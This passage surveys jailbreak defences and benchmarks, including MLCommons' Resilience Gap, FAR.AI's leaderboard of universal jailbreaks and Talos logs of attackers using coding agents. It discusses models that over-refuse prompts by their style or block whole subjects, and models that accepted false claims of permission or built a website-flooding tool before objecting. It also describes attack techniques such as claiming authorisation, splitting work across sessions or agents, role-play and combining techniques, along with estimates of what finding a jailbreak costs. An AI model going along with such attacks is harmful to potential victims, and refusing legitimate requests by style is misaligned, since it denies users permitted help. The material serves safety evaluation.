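GuardNet's development offers some support for Peng and colleagues' finding that the variety of examples matters more than the amount of training. The first version scored 0.46 on a data set left out of training. A wider range of training data raised the score on held-out prompts to 0.87 with no change to the network's design. Stronger measures against overfitting, applied to the same data, added only about 0.05. When the team later removed sources whose licences were too restrictive, the score fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered only 0.02 of that. The sizes of these changes are rough because the team didn't use the same test throughout.

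### Training on plain requests alone

*AttentionSwitch*, the defence that rescales some of a model's attention heads, worked about as well without jailbreaks in its training data as with them, which is evidence that defences do not mostly learn their examples. Five open models rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when the harmful training examples were all plain requests, and 96.58% when they came from three families of attack. Each training set had only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. Changing the random seed for training can shift the average by about as much as the difference between these two figures.

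The test had nine families, with 235 prompts in each. Six of them were machine-generated strings, found by related search methods, so they are less varied than the number suggests. The others were plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and requests that another language model had repeatedly rewritten. The models were also fairly robust to begin with, rejecting about 71% of attacks with no added defence. These are the average rejection rates, in per cent, for each broad type:

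| Type of attack | No defence | Trained on plain requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4 | 99.3 |
| Machine-generated strings (six families) | 74.1 | 96.7 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 |
| Rewriting by another model | 48.9 | 93.8 |

The average rejection rate was high, and no family of attacks usually succeeded. The lowest rejection rate was 84.7%, for rewritten requests against DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which was still more than double the rate without the defence. The defence slightly increased refusals of harmless XSTest requests, from 8.6% to 10.3%.

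Models trained on the mixed data sometimes did worse against the attacks it contained than models trained on plain requests alone. The DeepSeek model rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but 72.8% after training on the mixture. The mixture had only five examples from each family, which may be too few. Training on 15 human-written jailbreaks gave the best average, 98.3%, with about half as many failures as training on plain requests. Collected attacks were therefore useful, though the models could resist most jailbreaks without training on any.

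Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the contrast with WildJailbreak, where training on plain requests did little against disguised ones. WildJailbreak's model had no safety training to build on. The method here takes its example refusals from each model's own behaviour, so it doesn't have to teach the model how to refuse.

A defence that generalises well to unfamiliar families of old attacks can still fail against a familiar method aimed directly at it. *AttentionSwitch* also tested the defence trained on plain requests against attacks developed on the defended models, using string search and repeated rewriting. The average rejection rate was 85.2%, so about 15% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 5% for the same two families in the static test. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of rewriting rose from 1.7% to 21.7%, not far below the 28.5% with no defence.

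### What real attackers type

All these tests assume that the collected prompts resemble what attackers send. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, examines prompts from people who used AI for hacking, fraud and related work. The prompts came from logs on computers running coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

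Talos found that most of the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model often accepted the claim. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some attackers spread the work over several sessions so that no single request revealed the purpose. In one operation, more than a dozen agents each handled a small part, and Talos saw little or no sign that any safeguard had intervened.

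Models refused in some cases. One objected to helping build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after supplying a basic version. Another declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. When one attacker's model refused, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which no training of the first model could have prevented.

The logs are not a representative sample, because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. More careful attackers may use more elaborate methods. The logs also cover mainly computer crime, where a plausible excuse for a request is easy to find, so they provide little evidence about attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters for those subjects handle requests from different users and leave less room for excuses.

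Still, the logs look more like Young's business and research prompts than like the role-play and machine-generated strings that fill many public collections. That makes the low scores on Young's new prompts important even if memorising had nothing to do with them. It also makes the problem of labelling worse. A security tester and a criminal can send the same request with the same claim of permission, and Talos found logs that seemed to belong to legitimate researchers. If a share $q$ of the people who send a given text are malicious, a filter that reads only the text must be wrong for at least

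$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

of them. With $q=0.3$, the best it can do is let everyone through and be wrong about 30%. More training examples can't reduce this error. The developer needs other information, such as proof of authorisation or the history of the account.

Real misuse also tends to take more than one prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2026 conference paper by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, addresses this with a collection of 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students in Rome tried to get round the safeguards of Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. They succeeded in 185 conversations, or 13.6%. Role-play and fiction appeared in about half of the conversations. Methods that gradually corrupt the context succeeded 17.2% of the time, compared with 9.4% for encoding and other disguises. Asking directly worked 6.4% of the time.

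The researchers then showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of the attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included a list of known techniques. With the list, it caught 13 attempts it had previously missed and missed 2 it had previously caught, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the test included no harmless conversations, so the list may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation.

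These conversations are closer to real use than single prompts, but they are still a classroom exercise. The students averaged about three adversarial prompts per conversation, and some of their tasks, such as extracting a hidden word, have little to do with crime. By contrast, one operation in the Talos logs involved more than 4,200 tool actions over two sessions.

Testing with single prompts can also rank models in the wrong order. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five American companies. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports that attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for longer conversations, and that the models ranked differently in the two tests. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends that developers publish success rates for each family of attack with every release, and manually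 review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

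## MLCommons and FAR.AI: outside tests built from known attacks

Once a tester publishes a set of attacks, nobody can be sure whether a later model that resists them is robust or just saw them in training. Two tests from 2026 try to avoid this problem. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared benchmarks, keeps its attacks secret. FAR.AI samples from a pool of attack combinations too large for any developer to train on in full. Both tests rely almost entirely on known techniques, so neither can measure how a defence would handle a new one.

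### The same request with and without an attack

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent each harmful request to a system in plain form and again after an attack had disguised it. They kept the settings and the automated judge the same, so that any change in the share of safe answers should come from the disguise. They call the change the Resilience Gap:

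$$\text{Resilience Gap}=S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{attack}}$$

$S_{\text{plain}}$ is the percentage of plain requests that get a safe answer, and $S_{\text{attack}}$ is the percentage for disguised requests. A model that answers 95% of plain requests safely but only 75% of disguised ones has a gap of 20 percentage points.

The 264 requests cover 11 subjects, such as violent crime, privacy and weapons of mass harm, with 24 requests for each. To choose them, the team tried about 12,000 public prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely. Among these, it favoured prompts that most systems had handled safely, because an attack can only break a refusal if the system refuses the original request. The team then applied 12 attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but left one out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

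Across eight models with downloadable weights, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. A preliminary version of the benchmark found an average drop in safety of 19.81 points across 39 text models, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models have improved.

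The attacks had the largest effect on subjects that models usually refuse. The share of answers that were unsafe rose from 1.56% (three of 192) to 16.67% for violent crime, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. Under attack, the rates for all 11 subjects were between 14.8% and 22.7%. Maple and colleagues think the disguises stop models from recognizing the request, so their extra caution about some subjects no longer helps.

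Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format 32.8%. Attacks that mainly changed the surface of the text, such as by encoding it, succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time. Some of these may have failed because the model couldn't decode the request, not because of any safety measure.

### Systems that did better under attack

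Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave unsafe answers less often to disguised requests than to plain ones, so their gaps were negative. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand some disguised requests, that the judge may have misread some unusual answers, or that the models may have detected the jailbreak and refused because of its style. Their data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

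WildJailbreak's experiments show how a model could get a negative gap by refusing prompts because of their style. The version trained only on disguised harmful prompts gave harmful answers to 32.1% of plain harmful requests but only 1.0% of disguised ones, which would be a gap of about −31 points. It also refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. The version trained on all four kinds of prompt would also have a negative gap, of −1.4 points, but it refused only 1.6% of disguised harmless prompts. A tester therefore can't tell from a negative gap alone whether a model is refusing the style or the content, and has to put harmless requests through the same attacks to find out.

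Maple and colleagues may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. They also suggest that refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak might do little harm, because such prompts have few socially beneficial uses. This seems plausible for machine-generated strings, which ordinary users have no reason to type, but less so for role-play and structured formats, which people use all the time. Refusing prompts for their style also doesn't stop attackers like those in the Talos logs, who mostly wrote ordinary requests and claimed to have permission.

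A negative gap can also hide a serious weakness, because the benchmark averages over 11 attacks. If one attack always worked on a model and the other ten never did, the unsafe rate under attack would be 9.1%, lower than the average rate for plain requests. Something like this may have happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, reports that low-skill attackers succeeded against this model 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked without changes.

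Model size may affect the gap. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. But the dividing line was 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B, which counted as large, is almost exactly on it. Counting it as small would cut the smaller group's mean gap to about 16 points or less. Maple and colleagues call the size difference preliminary.

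### What the judge's errors do to the results

The automated judge scores each answer on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. For most subjects, the top score on either marks the answer as unsafe, so an answer that gives no usable help can still count as unsafe. On 859 answers labelled by people, the judge rated 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

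These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would give an unsafe rate of 37.9% even to a model whose answers were all safe, but the reported rates are only 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's typical answer, which may often be a plain refusal.

The true error rates are therefore unknown, and they may differ between plain and disguised requests. Suppose the attacks had no effect, so that 5% of answers were unsafe in both cases, and the judge still missed 16.4% of those. If it also wrongly flagged 7% of the safe answers to plain requests and 15% of the safe answers to disguised ones, it would report rates close to the published ones. This extreme case is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, because so many other studies have found that jailbreaks work. But Maple and colleagues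 say that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge, so the judge's errors could account for some of the gap.

MLCommons prefers to grade each model against a reference model, arguing that shared errors partly cancel out. But shared false alarms don't cancel in a ratio. If the reference model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and another model does so 8% of the time, the second is four times worse and should get the lowest grade, "Poor", which starts at three times the reference rate. If the judge catches every unsafe answer but also wrongly flags 10% of safe answers from both, the measured rates are 11.8% and 17.2%. The ratio is then only about 1.46, which earns a "Good".

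Nine reviewers agreed closely on the verdicts for 40 answers, but only one person labelled each of the others, so better human labels would help. Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of labels and a new judge for the next version.

### The costs of a secret test

MLCommons withholds the identity of the attacks, the disguised prompts and the models that make up the judge. If it published them, developers could train on the prompts or tune their models to satisfy the judge, and attackers could reuse whatever worked. Approved auditors can see the full records, and one member organization has reviewed the attack code.

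The test is only partly secret, because the plain requests come from a public practice set. A developer who trained on that set could make a model refuse more of the plain requests. If the training didn't carry over to disguised requests, the Resilience Gap would grow, and the model would look less resilient even though it was no easier to attack. MLCommons intends to switch to a private set. The attacks are also adapted from existing work, so developers may have trained on the same techniques without knowing what was in the test.

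Secrecy also limits which models MLCommons can test. Sending the prompts to a company's service would hand them to that company, so this version covers only models with downloadable weights. It therefore leaves out the services with the most elaborate safety stacks, such as those at Anthropic and OpenAI. (Terms of service that may forbid this kind of testing were another reason.)

Outsiders who can't see the attacks also have to trust how the team prepared them. The team chose each attack's settings by trying them on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B. Settings that work best on these older models may be weaker against newer ones, just as injections written for Gemini 2.0 were weaker against Gemini 2.5. This could be another reason the gaps among the large models are small.

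Qwen 2.5 7B was also one of the eight models tested, and one attack used it to write prompts. Maple and colleagues calculate that leaving out that attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade. But the team had also partly tuned the other attacks on Qwen, and the calculation doesn't correct for that.

### Sampling from a hundred million combinations

For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke jailbreaks down into 67 component techniques. It took most of them from papers, code repositories and forums, then rewrote them because developers often block the exact wording of a well-known prompt. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, and FAR.AI calls each complete combination a variant.

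The size of the pool protects the test against memorised prompts. A developer who trained on a million random variants would have covered at most 1% of the pool, or about ten of any 1,000 that FAR.AI drew at random. But the 67 techniques stay the same, so a filter could learn to recognise each of them and pass the test without getting better at stopping others. FAR.AI encourages developers to generate training data by combining techniques in this way. As more of them do so, a good score may become weaker evidence about other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the set over time, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) mentions that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

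In July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random variants and 500 assembled by one experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each domain. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each variant on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tried on the full set. FAR.AI counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

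| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's variants worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random ones. The expert hadn't tailored them to either model, and improved the odds mainly by leaving out techniques that rarely help. Across the two models and five domains, success rates for the expert and the random search ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). Random testing takes little effort and therefore seems to be a good way to find where a model is weak, though it greatly understates how often a skilled person would succeed.

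Newer versions aren't always safer. An expert variant could act as a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.3 but not on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models.

Even if none of 1,000 random variants is a universal jailbreak, up to 0.3% of the pool could be, at 95% confidence. In a pool of 100 million, that would be 300,000 jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failed attempts make such a high number less likely, because the expert concentrated on the most promising techniques.

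### A judge that misses successes

FAR.AI's judge errs in the opposite direction from MLCommons'. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer passes three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and amount of harmful detail. On 600 answers labelled by people, it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

If the judge's misses fell evenly on all jailbreaks, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%. These misses may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no recorded universal jailbreaks in biology.

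The judge's misses can't be spread evenly across jailbreaks, though. It missed 27% of the successes for explosives, so an even spread would have kept every jailbreak below 75% there too, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both models. The strongest jailbreaks probably produce detailed answers that the judge recognises more easily. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

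FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. It cites research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much worse at their tasks. But the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 reduced its accuracy, so some of the jailbreaks FAR.AI counted may be less useful to an attacker than they look.

### Different defences with the same score

*AI Security Leaderboard* also reports results for the requests without any jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each company's service blocked before the model wrote anything, averaged over the two equal halves of the request set.

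| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Biological | 82 | 99 | 100 | 90 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6 | 0 | 100 | 11 |
| Explosives | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 | 100 | 88 |

All four services block most plain biology requests at this stage, and biology is the only domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on any of them. This suggests the companies have put the most work into their biology filters.

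In chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both block only about 1% of plain requests up front, but only Gemini had universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage probably comes from a later layer, such as the model's own training or a filter on its answers, though its input filter might instead react more strongly to disguised requests than to plain ones.

Fable 5 blocked every plain request in all five domains. Its perfect score may therefore mean that its filters recognise these subjects through many disguises, or that they block large parts of each subject, harmful or not. FAR.AI's test contains no harmless requests, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

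Without the attacks, the requests would have shown little difference between these models. Even with ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Grok 4.5 gave harmful answers to 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The average costs of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But most attackers need only one jailbreak, and several of those found may be near copies of one another. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost for an attacker who tries variants one at a time and stops at the first that works:

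$$\text{cost}=\bar c\;\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\;\frac{N}{W}\;R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each variant on $K_1=8$ requests, and the share $\bar s$ that pass get a full test of $K=103$ attempts, so the bracket is the average number of attempts per variant. $N$ is the number of variants FAR.AI tested and $W$ is the number it would expect to pass both stages, so $N/W$ is how many variants the attacker has to try. $R$ is 1 if the successful variants are all different and larger if they resemble one another.

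Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, and 2% pass both stages. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant, costing about 88 cents, and goes through 50 variants. The expected cost is about $44, or $88 if the near copies make $R$ equal to 2.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 costs $206. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for the same model and domain, apparently by dividing the spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Both methods rank the models the same way, but the dollar amounts shouldn't be taken literally. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

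If no variant works, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead uses the largest $W$ that is reasonably consistent with finding nothing. If the expected number of successes is $W$, the chance of seeing none is about

$$e^{-W}$$

which falls to 5% when $W$ is about 3. Putting 3 into the formula gives a lower bound, which FAR.AI reports as about $14,200. At 95% confidence, an attacker using this method would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

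The bound depends on how many variants FAR.AI tested as well as on how strong the model is. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many and still found nothing, $N$ and the bound would both have doubled. The bound is the same for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on the two weaker models, so it can't be used to rank them.

The published bound may also be too high for an attacker who screens variants. If almost no variants pass the screen, this attacker makes about 8 attempts per variant, compared with 103 for one who doesn't screen. The formula would then give a bound about 13 times lower, or roughly $1,100. FAR.AI reports $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens.

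An attack can also cause serious trouble without being universal. A cybersecurity jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension only weeks before FAR.AI tested the model. That jailbreak has since been addressed, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI's count would exclude a jailbreak that works on only some hacking requests.

### Attackers who adapt, and the hours they need

FAR.AI left out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses. It did include follow-up messages, but these were scripted and stayed the same whatever the model wrote. Adaptive attacks take too many resources to run across so many variants and requests, and FAR.AI acknowledges that they work best against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the models at the top. Google found with Gemini 2.5 that a defence can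 hold up well against fixed attacks and still fail when attackers adapt.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about this work, compares two models released six months apart. The older one took about 10 minutes and the newer one more than seven hours. By December 2025, the institute had broken every model it had tried.

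The times also varied with the subject and the company. On one model, jailbreaks for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, and those for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' work on safeguards. In a public attack competition, scores on a benchmark of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$).

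Measuring expert time accounts for attackers adapting their methods, which FAR.AI's dollar figures don't, but the result depends on who is attacking. The ten-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, so it mostly measures how long the team took to try that attack. The institute's attackers have also become more skilled, so seven hours for a newer model may understate how much harder it was to break. Davies calls time a rough measure. Neither hours nor dollars account for other people reusing a jailbreak after its discovery, which takes almost no time or money until the developer blocks it.

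### What FAR.AI asks of each layer

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires a developer to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails has a weakness other companies already know how to fix, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

*AI Security Leaderboard* has advice for most layers of the safety stack:

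- **Input and output filters** should be able to read common encodings, structured data and text inside images. Developers shouldn't rely on them alone, because indirect phrasing often gets past them.
- **The model's training** should teach it to put the developer's and operator's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't redefine its role or switch off its refusals. FAR.AI also suggests training it to reason about conflicting instructions before it acts.
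- **Activation monitors** should look for signs of a harmful answer before the model has written it.
- **Reasoning monitors** should read the working notes that many models write before answering. These notes may reveal a harmful plan even if the final answer is in code, and they don't have to follow the user's instructions about style.

FAR.AI also recommends testing combinations of attacks and turning each newly found jailbreak into a template for future tests. It bases this advice on companies' published defences and its own experience of attacking models. The July tests don't show how much each layer would help, because FAR.AI attacked complete services from outside and never switched a layer off.

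### Newer models and a common standard

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the stronger models that companies have released since July. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions and keeps its test items private. In results dated November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against Astra and 44% against Neon. These figures show that attackers can still get past both models' safeguards, but they count single successes, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks.

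*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes a way to make such results comparable. Companies would report their results on shared benchmarks, how often their safeguards block harmless requests, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how capable the model is once they are bypassed. The MLCommons and FAR.AI tests don't measure how often harmless requests are blocked. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests, including disguised ones, with answers to harmless ones. However, four of its five component tests are public, so developers could train on them.

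GovAI also recommends reporting results separately for each way a company offers a model, because the safeguards may differ. FAR.AI tested models through companies' developer interfaces, so its results may not apply to the same models in a chat app or on another company's platform. GovAI proposes eventually combining results for the whole safety stack, including account controls and monitoring after release, into "safeguard levels" that would indicate which kinds of attacker a service can withstand. It also recommends tightening the requirements as models become more useful for biological work, with special access for vetted scientists.

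A common standard would also need a way to compare the severity of jailbreaks, since both tests count successes without measuring how much harm each could do. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity rating modelled on the one used for software flaws. The rating's criteria resemble those of the scale Anthropic drafted with other companies.
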